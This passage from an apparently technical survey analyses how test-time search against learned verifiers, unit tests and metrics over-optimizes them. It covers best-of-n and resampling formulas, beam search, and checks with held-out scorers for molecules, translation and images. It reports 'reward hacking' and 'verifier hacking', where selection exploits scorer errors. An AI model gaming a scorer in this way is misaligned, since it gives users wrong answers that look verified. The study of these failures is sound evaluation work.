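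More search also helped on larger formulas, with 50 variables and 218 three-variable clauses:

| Parallel candidates | Formulas solved out of 100 | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 99.10% |
| 64 | 7 | 99.10% |
| 128 | 18 | 99.27% |
| 1,024 | 43 | 99.63% |

A formula with 99.1 per cent of its clauses satisfied still has about two unsatisfied clauses. An evaluator who used only the clause percentage would see no benefit in going from 8 candidates to 64, though the number of solved formulas rose from 2 to 7. That rise could be chance because so few formulas were solved, but the rise to 43 is too large to be chance.

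### Energies written from the rules

When people know the rules of a puzzle, they can write an energy instead of learning one. *Energy-Guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) does this for Sudoku, a mix of five pencil-puzzle types, and mazes with a single solution. A recursive model that doesn't use the energy generated 128 candidates per puzzle, and several methods chose among the same candidates. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

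| Selection method | Sudoku | Pencil puzzles | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 89.31 | 68.44 | 89.10 |
| Majority vote | 97.90 | 79.07 | 97.80 |
| Model's learned stopping score | 98.54 | 83.39 | 97.30 |
| Model's confidence in its digits or cells | 98.58 | 80.73 | 97.80 |
| Energy written from the rules | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |
| Oracle selection | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |

The energy's match with the oracle is unsurprising because, on a puzzle with one solution, any board that obeys every rule and keeps the clues is that solution. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that they did not compare their energy with a plain rule checker. The energy is mainly useful here as a control, like the exact scorer in the robot experiments. On 14 of the 301 pencil puzzles, the learned stopping score failed to pick a solution that was among its candidates. Its improvement was about three-quarters of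 the most that selection could have given.

Zhao and Tang also plot the mean energy of the selected maze solutions alongside accuracy at each depth from 1 to 64. The rule-based energy falls smoothly over most of that range. The stopping score and confidence soon level off, and after that they are of little use for judging whether further computation helps. Johansson also plots energy and correctness together during the loop, while Du and colleagues report accuracy for different numbers of steps but not the corresponding energy.

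Longer computation may also reduce accuracy without any exploitation. The rule-based energy selected correct solutions for 999 of 1,000 mazes at depth 16 and 993 of 1,000 at depth 64. It matched the oracle at both depths, so the extra failures came from the candidates, not the selection. The difference of six mazes could be due to chance.

### Combining the generator and the verifier

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), applies energy descent to language and images. Their model starts from a random prediction, such as random probabilities for the next word, and improves it by descending a learned energy. They report that extra computation at test time improved its language performance by 29 per cent more than it improved a standard Transformer's, the usual type of language model.

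They also claim that the design resolves a problem with separate generators and verifiers, which can develop "adversarial dynamics" when one optimizes against the other. Their model generates predictions by following the verifier's slope, but it still follows that slope where the verifier is wrong. The invalid Sudoku boards of Du and colleagues and the maze detours of Chen and colleagues both arose in systems where one energy guided the search and scored the result, so combining the two roles doesn't by itself prevent exploitation.

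Zhao and Tang tested whether such an energy can choose between finished predictions. They used a fixed Energy-Based Transformer with 45 million parameters and drew eight candidate predictions for each of 33,000 documents. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. Choosing the candidate with the lowest learned energy reduced perplexity by 0.020 per cent, from 44.189 to 44.180. Averaging the eight candidates reduced it by 0.094 per cent.

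The learned energy therefore gave almost no help in choosing among the eight candidates. They may have been too similar for the choice to matter, and an oracle comparison like the one for puzzles would show how much improvement was possible. The experiment also compares only completed descents, so it doesn't measure how much the descent improves on its random starting point.

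## Learned verifiers on mathematics and code problems

A program can check the final answers to many mathematics and code problems. A mathematics benchmark stores the correct answer to each problem, and a programming benchmark runs each submitted program on test inputs. If the loop selects answers with a learned verifier and has no access to the stored answers, the share of selected answers that are correct can serve as the reference measure.

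Problems with right-or-wrong answers allow a clean test because the proxy score and the reference measure can share a scale. If the verifier gives each answer a probability of being right, the average of these probabilities over the selected answers is a forecast of their accuracy. The evaluator can also separate the generator's right answers from its wrong ones. The scores of the two groups and the generator's accuracy determine how often selection succeeds.

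Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a verifier to judge solutions and returned the highest-ranked of many candidates. This improved accuracy significantly, but the gains began to shrink beyond several hundred candidates as accuracy fell. Snell, Lee and colleagues later reported over-optimization of a step-level verifier in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024).

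### Resampling until the verifier accepts

In the simplest loop, the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the generator keeps drawing until the verifier accepts one. Let p be the probability that a single draw is right. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A draw is both right and accepted with probability p × TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The loop returns only accepted answers, so

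accuracy = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose each draw is correct with probability 0.3, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, 300 are correct and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers is therefore 270/340, or 79.4 per cent. The loop takes about three draws on average to accept an answer, and a larger budget cannot raise accuracy above 79.4 per cent because the search ends at the first acceptance.

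Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Accuracy would rise only to 81.1 per cent if the verifier accepted every correct answer, but to 88.5 per cent if its false positive rate were halved. Rejecting a correct answer mainly means more sampling, since the generator will usually produce another correct one.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and averaging p over questions first can be badly misleading. Suppose p is 0.59 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, so the average is still 0.3. With the same verifier, accuracy is 92.8 per cent on the easy questions and 8.3 per cent on the hard ones. The average accuracy is therefore 50.6 per cent, not the 79.4 per cent the formula gives for p = 0.3. On the hard questions, nearly every answer the verifier accepts is wrong, even though it rejects nine wrong answers in ten.

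### Graded scores and the top of the ranking

Most learned verifiers give a graded score, and the loop can accept every answer that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F for every threshold, from the strictest at the bottom left to the most lenient at the top right.

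Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and p together determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a question:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × n × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The integral adds up the ways a wrong answer can win. Any of the n draws can win, which gives the factor n, and each draw is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a fraction F of wrong answers score higher than a given wrong draw, ψ(F) is the probability that another draw scores lower than it. The wrong draw wins if all n − 1 other draws score lower.

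At n = 2, this formula simplifies to a gain of p(1 − p)(2A − 1) over a single draw, where A is the area under the ROC curve. A equals the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so like selection error it describes only a choice between two answers. At n = 1,000, an answer that outscores 99 per cent of draws has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of outscoring all the other 999. Nearly all selected answers therefore come from the extreme top of the ranking, which contributes very little to A.

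In the limit, only the slope of the curve at the bottom left matters. This slope compares how often right and wrong answers receive the very highest scores. If it equals s, and T is zero when F is zero, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy approaches

s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

Accuracy approaches 79.4 per cent when the slope is 9, as in the earlier example, the accuracy of a single draw when the slope is 1, and zero when the slope is 0. If some right answers outscore every wrong answer, it approaches 100 per cent. Resampling has the same limits as its threshold gets stricter.

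The following table shows how little the top of the ranking affects small searches. All three verifiers are based on the one above, with p = 0.3, and break ties at random. In the second and third rows, a small share of answers scores higher than all the others.

| Verifier | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects only | 46.8% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 1% of wrong answers come top | 46.6% | 74.4% | 40.2% | 0.1% |
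| 1% of right answers come top | 46.8% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 99.0% |

At n = 2, a benchmark would need many thousands of questions to tell these verifiers apart. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, there are others that match its results as closely as one likes up to any chosen n, but eventually reach zero or perfect accuracy as n grows.

If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score is never weaker evidence that an answer is right, so best-of-n accuracy cannot fall as n grows. A real fall in accuracy on a question therefore shows that the curve for that question is not concave. Even when the curve is concave, small searches cannot show whether accuracy will stall or keep rising towards 100 per cent.

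To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues used open Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers reasoned about each answer and rated it from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged five ratings per answer. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and found that the formulas predicted accuracy closely. This result is mainly a check of the mathematics, because they estimated the ROC curves from the same answers they used to simulate the searches.

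The experiments also produced real examples of late divergence. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then separated. Across the GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well in small searches but clearly differed in larger ones. A developer who compared them only at small n would have seen no reason to choose the larger verifier.

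### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. If each group's scores are normally distributed, its highest score among n draws is roughly

mean + standard deviation × √(2 log n)

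The difference between the groups' means stays the same as n grows, while the difference between their standard deviations counts for more and more. Right answers can therefore score higher on average and win small searches, yet lose large ones because the scores of wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover as

n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

where μ is a group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2 instead, n* is about 7. The formula ignores how often the generator is right and gives only a rough scale, not the exact n at which accuracy peaks.

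Accuracy can follow four patterns, depending on how it starts and where it ends:

| Right answers usually outscore wrong ones? | Group that supplies the highest scores at large n | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Rises |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| No | Right | Falls, then rises |
| No | Wrong | Falls |

The rise and fall in the second row matches the earlier case of a scorer whose errors vary most on the worst answers.

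Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), a benchmark of formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. In 71 per cent of the cases they tabulated, right answers had the higher mean score but wrong answers had the larger variance. Under the normal model, this means that the accuracy of the top-scored answer eventually falls as more answers are sampled.

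Even so, average accuracy was still rising at the largest n the researchers tested. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on all problems with the percentage on the subset where they found reward hacking, their term for accuracy that rises and then falls.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Subset, n = 32 | Subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
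| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

So a rising average can hide a collapse on some problems. The size of that collapse is uncertain, though, because estimates from a pool become unreliable as n approaches the pool's size. At n = 8,192, the top-scoring of the 10,000 answers wins more than half of the simulated searches, and problems chosen because their curves fall will include some where that answer was wrong by chance. Drawing a fresh pool for the same problems would show how much of the fall is real.

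A larger variance among wrong answers also gives little indication of when the fall will come. For one set of GSM8K answers, n* calculated from the published means and variances is around 20 for a reward model called RAMO and above a billion for Skywork's Llama-based model. These figures are only illustrative because they pool answers from different problems. The normal model also often fits poorly. In one set of MATH answers scored by the smallest Skywork model, the scores passed a normality test for 45 per cent of the groups of right answers and 23 per cent of the groups of wrong ones.

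### Step-by-step search that discards the right path

When a verifier rates partial solutions, its mistakes affect which solutions get completed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with plain sampling on GSM8K and MATH. At each step, their beam search generated eight candidate partial solutions for each one it kept. They used two kinds of learned verifier: a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct, and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

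The table shows how many percentage points higher coverage was with beam search than with plain sampling on MATH when both produced the same number of complete solutions. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one complete solution reached the right answer. The generator was DeepSeekMath 7B, and level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Verifier | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
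|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The search did better than plain sampling when producing a single solution but worse when producing many. It also needed much more computation, because it generated eight candidates for each one it kept. The search fell further behind on types of problem missing from the training data. With the outcome value model and 32 solutions, its deficit on level 5 problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the training data excluded that level.

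Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. When search with the outcome value model failed, 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, depending on the setting, came from discarding every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the generator had not produced one.

Coverage counts a problem as solved when plain sampling produces one right solution among 32, even if the user would receive a wrong answer. Something must still pick out the right solution, and the verifier that mis-scored partial solutions might also mis-score complete ones. A search that concentrates on similar solutions will tend to lose coverage even if its top choice improves. The comparison therefore shows that the verifier eliminates useful candidates, but not whether beam search or best-of-32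 would return more right answers.

A second experiment is closer to a test of exploitation. At every step, the verifier chose eight partial solutions to keep, and the researchers increased the number of candidates it chose from. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. As the number of candidates at the first step rose to as many as 256, an oracle found valid candidates on more problems, but the verifier's success improved only slightly, levelled off or declined.

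### Unit tests are verifiers too

Unit tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. They are written rather than learned, so no training error can make them overrate a program. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that they can still miss mistakes on inputs that nobody included. The acceptance formula therefore also applies to a search against incomplete tests.

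If the tests accept every correct program, TPR is 1 and only the false positive rate matters. With p = 0.3, accuracy rises to 46 per cent if the tests reject half of the wrong programs, and to 63 per cent if they reject three-quarters. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) applies this idea by constructing artificial verifiers of different strengths, which reject about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs. It compares them with the public and private tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and uses both sets of tests together for the final evaluation.

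Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false positives from ordinary tests. They resampled programs for two benchmarks of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, until one passed the original tests, then checked it with much larger test suites. They drew at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task and at least 50 for each MBPP task.

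Weaker models produced more false positives. For some of them, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no amount of resampling would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. If the researchers had used the original tests for both selection and evaluation, every false positive would have counted as a success.

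The false positive rate also rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each draw is independent of earlier ones. The model solves easy tasks in a few attempts, so the programs that first pass after many attempts come mainly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Whether such attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a false positive a value of −c, and no answer a value of 0. Returning a program then has positive expected value only if the program is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). At c = 4 the threshold is 80 per cent, so even the verifier with 79.4 per cent accuracy would do slightly more harm than good. At this penalty, five attempts or fewer were best for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computation.

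The researchers also examined ten false positives by hand. One program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. An engineer can fix such gaps in a test suite by adding inputs, but a learned verifier has no list of checks to extend. The larger suites are also an imperfect reference, because some tasks don't specify how to treat an empty list and a reasonable program may therefore fail.

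### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

A verifier's false positive rate depends on which wrong answers the generator produces. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine datasets in areas including mathematics, logic, Sudoku and general knowledge. Their verifiers were ordinary language models prompted to judge an answer correct or incorrect, with no special training.

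*Verifier gain* is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy. An evaluator can estimate it from one round of judgements without running the search. In a test of 144 pairs of generators and verifiers with up to ten attempts per problem, pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

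Despite the correlation, precision can overstate the gain from resampling when it is calculated by pooling accepted answers from easy and hard problems. In the earlier example, where half the questions are easy and half are hard, pooled precision predicts a gain of 49 points, but resampling achieves 21.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a verifier from a different model family. Better solvers were also more accurate judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker solvers did. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Overall accuracy alone would have made the strongest models look like the best verifiers of their own answers.

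Shared errors are a plausible cause, since a model may accept the same faulty argument when checking an answer as it did when writing it. Lu and colleagues also found that verifier gain shrank as the generator's and verifier's answers became more similar. But part of the difference probably arises because a strong model has few errors left to correct in its own answers, while its score as a verifier for other families averages over weaker generators. Comparing self-checking with outside checking on the same generator would remove this effect.

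Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while answering. They searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. However, a model can write such phrases without checking its work effectively.

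### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Comparing final answers does not check whether the reasoning is valid. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Dorner and colleagues note that language models can also reach the correct number through flawed reasoning, so some of the partial solutions that Yu and colleagues counted as valid may be flawed.

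This affects the measurement when people need the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose that 30 per cent of a generator's solutions end in the right answer, but only 24 per cent also have sound working. If the verifier accepts 90 per cent of solutions with right answers, whether or not the working is sound, and 10 per cent of those with wrong answers, final-answer accuracy is again 79.4 per cent, but only 63.5 per cent of the returned solutions are sound. A search could also favour persuasive but invalid working without changing final-answer accuracy.

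An answer key can also mark correct answers wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* points out that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers. If a checker expects 1/2 and marks 0.5 wrong, a learned verifier that accepts 0.5 appears to have given a false positive. Before blaming exploitation for a fall in accuracy, an evaluator should therefore read a sample of the highest-scoring answers that the key marks wrong.

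Formal proofs avoid both problems because a proof checker examines every step and, as Stroebl and colleagues note, accepts no false proofs. The evaluator must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, since a correct proof of a different statement would also pass.

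## Checking the gain with a second, independent scorer

No program can decide whether a translation is faithful or whether a new molecule will block a protein, and human raters and laboratories are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a loop produces. For tasks like these, evaluators often use a second learned scorer. The loop searches with scorer A, and the evaluator then scores the loop's answers and the single pass's answers with scorer B, the held-out scorer. If A's score rises and B's does not, the loop has probably exploited errors that A makes and B does not.

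B is a fallible estimate like A, whereas a gold reward model defines the true score. The less B's errors resemble A's, the more useful the check is.

### What agreement between two scorers shows

We can split each score into the answer's quality V, an error c that both scorers make, and an error that only one of them makes:

A = V + c + a

B = V + c + b

We assume that all four parts are independent and normal, with averages of zero. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest A, which favours high values of V, c and a. It does not favour a high b, because B played no part in the choice. B's average score for the winner is therefore

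E[B | A] = A × (Var(V) + Var(c)) / (Var(V) + Var(c) + Var(a))

The formula for the winner's average quality is the same, except that the numerator contains only Var(V). The table gives the results for n = 100 when quality has variance 1 and A's two errors have a combined variance of 1, as in the earlier best-of-n example.

| Share of A's error variance that B shares | A's score | B's score | True quality |
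|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Half | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| All | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

B measures the gain correctly only when the scorers share no errors. When they share all their errors, B's estimate is twice the real gain.

An evaluator can't determine which row applies from the correlation between A and B on ordinary answers. If B is as noisy as A, the correlations for the three rows are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. But two very accurate scorers would also correlate strongly, and their agreement would be evidence that the gain is real.

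Scorers share errors when they learn from the same data, have similar architectures or inherit the same labellers' biases. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023), a study of molecule design, distinguishes two biases that affect checks with a second scorer. "Reusing bias" arises when training and evaluation draw on the same source of data, and "misspecification bias" arises when a predictor scores molecules far from its training data. Training the second scorer on fresh data addresses reusing bias, but both scorers may still be unreliable on the strange molecules that a search finds.

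### Three classifiers and one molecule search

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used two held-out scorers to find out which kind of error a search exploits. Their search programs designed molecules to raise a classifier's confidence that a molecule would be active against a particular protein. For each of three proteins they had between 667 and 842 tested molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. They divided each dataset at random into two parts with the same proportion of active molecules, then trained three classifiers:

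- The *optimization classifier* learned from the first part and guided the search.
- The *model control* learned from the same part but started from a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the second part.

All three scorers were random forests, collections of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score is the share of trees that classify it as active. If a molecule has a high optimization score but a low model-control score, the high score must come from peculiarities of one trained forest. If the data-control score is low, peculiarities of the training sample may also be a cause.

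Renz and colleagues ran three search methods. One recombined and mutated molecules, and another moved a swarm of candidates through a learned numerical representation of molecules. The third retrained its generator on its best results, so it is not a loop in the sense used here. The optimization score rose in every case, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the searches had exploited biases specific to the model and its data.

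Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that this conclusion depends on the untested assumption that ordinary molecules with high optimization scores also have high control scores. To test it, they set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the classifiers. They enlarged this held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants, which need no laboratory results because the test only compares scores.

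The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. On the dataset for the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. On all three datasets, the average difference between the two scores grew with the optimization score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. A search that only found more molecules like the best held-out ones would therefore show a large gap between the two scores.

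Langevin and colleagues then estimated how large a gap to expect at each stage of a search. They divided the range of optimization scores into 25 bins. For each molecule the search produced, they drew ten control scores at random from the held-out molecules in the same bin. They used the range containing 95 per cent of these draws as a tolerance interval. The control scores during the searches never fell below this interval, so the initial disagreement could account for the whole gap.

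This test is lenient because the interval covers 95 per cent of scores for individual molecules, but the researchers compared it with curves that average over many molecules. An average can drop well below its expected value and still stay inside the interval. The method also has no data for optimization scores above the highest in the held-out set, the range where a search is most likely to go wrong. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited biases.

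They also repeated the searches on two tasks where the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules, and the control scores then stayed close to the optimization score. For one task, they had paired similar molecules and put one of each pair into each training set. Pairing makes the classifiers agree, but it also makes the data control less independent, because its training molecules are nearly the same as the optimization classifier's. For the other task, they used larger forests and required at least three training molecules in each final group of a tree, which makes a forest less likely to memorize single molecules. In both tasks, they also started the searches from held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database, so better agreement between the classifiers may not be the only reason the control scores stayed close.

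The molecules were not useful even though the scores agreed. Some had repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur-sulphur bonds, which the researchers describe as highly unlike drugs. The control scores did not reflect this problem, presumably because none of the classifiers had learned to penalize such structures.

The dispute is partly about which gap matters. An optimization score that overstates activity is misleading even if it overstated activity by as much before the search. But a raw difference between A and B cannot show that the search made A less reliable. To test that, the evaluator first needs to score unoptimized answers with both scorers and fit a curve that predicts B from A, as in the Sudoku example. If the loop's answers score lower on B than the curve predicts, the search has changed the relationship between the scorers. In the second row of the table above, the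 curve predicts B = 0.75 × A, or 2.66, so B's result would match the prediction exactly even though the true quality is only 1.77.

### Translation metrics that rise together

Machine translation is a good field for testing the two-scorer check because it has many automatic metrics. Lexical metrics such as chrF measure how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference translation. Neural metrics such as COMET and MetricX are networks trained to predict translation quality.

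Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected one with a metric. Some metrics need no reference, so the selection is ordinary best-of-n. For metrics that do need one, the researchers used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each candidate with all the others as stand-in references and keeps the one with the highest average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, a single pass that always takes the most probable next piece of text. These are average scores over 14 language pairs:

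| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 |

When translations are selected with any one of the three neural metrics, their scores on the other two also rise. An evaluator who selected with one metric and checked with another would therefore have reported a confirmed gain. But human raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding when translations were selected with a single neural metric. They rated the translations selected with MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference, worse than the greedy ones, even though the selected translations scored higher on six other neural metrics.

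In one example of a shared error, the Chinese source has a seller saying that an item has not been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with MetricX or with XCOMET-XXL gave the same fluent translation, which wrongly says that the item is not in stock. Both metrics also scored this translation above the accurate greedy one when given a human reference, so using either to check the other would have missed the mistake. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation (0.70 vs. 0.83 and 0.68 vs. 0.74, respectively).

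The fall in chrF is a warning, but it does not show that quality fell by the same amount. A good translation can use different words from the reference, and selection by a neural metric may favour such wording. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, note that lexical metrics may be biased against translations selected by neural ones. A held-out scorer can therefore understate a gain as well as overstate it.

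Pombal and colleagues compared selection by a metric with an improvement that no metric had guided, to separate the effect of selection from ordinary disagreement between metrics. When they replaced a 7-billion-parameter translation model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved in over 70 per cent of cases. When they kept the smaller model and used COMET to select among 20 candidates, the metrics still agreed in about 63 per cent of cases. But most of the disagreements now favoured COMET, and COMET scores rose even for translations whose chrF had not changed. Selecting with BLEURT, another neural metric, distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same direction, but less strongly.

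This comparison applies the lesson of the molecule dispute to individual answers, because averages over a whole test set can hide the problem. In a 2024 translation competition, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET for selection first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. The organizers' automatic ranking combined two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, so leaving out COMET was not enough to prevent the disagreement.

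Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores by training a model on unselected translations to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. For selected translations, they replaced the actual COMET score with the prediction. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human rankings, corrected COMET scored 0.685 on comparisons with the strongest systems, and uncorrected COMET scored 0.678. Across all systems, both scored 0.828. One likely reason for the small gain is that selecting with COMET also inflates the neural metrics the model uses.

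Language models prompted or trained to act as judges showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. Selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved their rating from another judge, InstructScore. Selecting with InstructScore also improved both ratings, but COMET and chrF scores fell in both cases.

### Image scorers that measure different things

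Neural translation metrics are largely designed to measure the same quality, but image scorers often measure different ones, so a disagreement between image scorers means something different. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for better images from FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Some starting noises lead to better images than others, so the simplest version of the search generates images from many random starting noises and keeps the one a scorer rates highest.

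The researchers used 200 text prompts, with a search budget for each equivalent to generating 96 images the ordinary way. The Aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's appearance and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human ratings and rankings that cover both qualities. As a further check, they had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image from 0 to 100 on five aspects, and averaged the grades.

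| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for a high Aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", but it could also be a trade-off in which the images really look better and match their prompts slightly less well. If two scorers measure different qualities, a fall in one shows that the search made that quality worse, but not that the rise in the other is false. Testing whether the search exploited the Aesthetic score would take a second, independent measure of appearance.

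The language-model grade rose with every selection method, which suggests that the searches helped overall. But the grade is also a learned score, and Ma and colleagues use it in place of human preference without having people judge these images.

A scorer that rates images one at a time cannot detect a loss of variety across them. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues generated images from category labels and selected those that a classifier most confidently assigned to the right category. As the search grew, the images became less varied, because the classifiers used for selection gave their highest scores to a narrow range of images. Each image could still pass a second classifier. Detecting the loss requires a measure such as FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones.

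### Ensembles and the errors they keep

A developer with several scorers can put all of them into the search and select by their average. In the model above, averaging k scorers divides the variance of their separate errors by k but leaves the shared error unchanged:

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(a)/k

The next table gives the true quality of the best-of-100 winner when quality and each scorer's total error both have variance 1.

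| Scorers averaged | No shared error | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

If the scorers shared no errors, using enough of them would match oracle selection. When half of their error variance is shared, five scorers already give most of the possible benefit, and adding more cannot remove the shared error.

Disagreement within the ensemble is limited as a warning signal in the same way, because it reflects only the errors that the scorers don't share. The largest underestimate that Bakshi and Bose found among their robot scorers was a factor of 2.8. In this model, that would mean the scorers shared about 87 per cent of their error variance.

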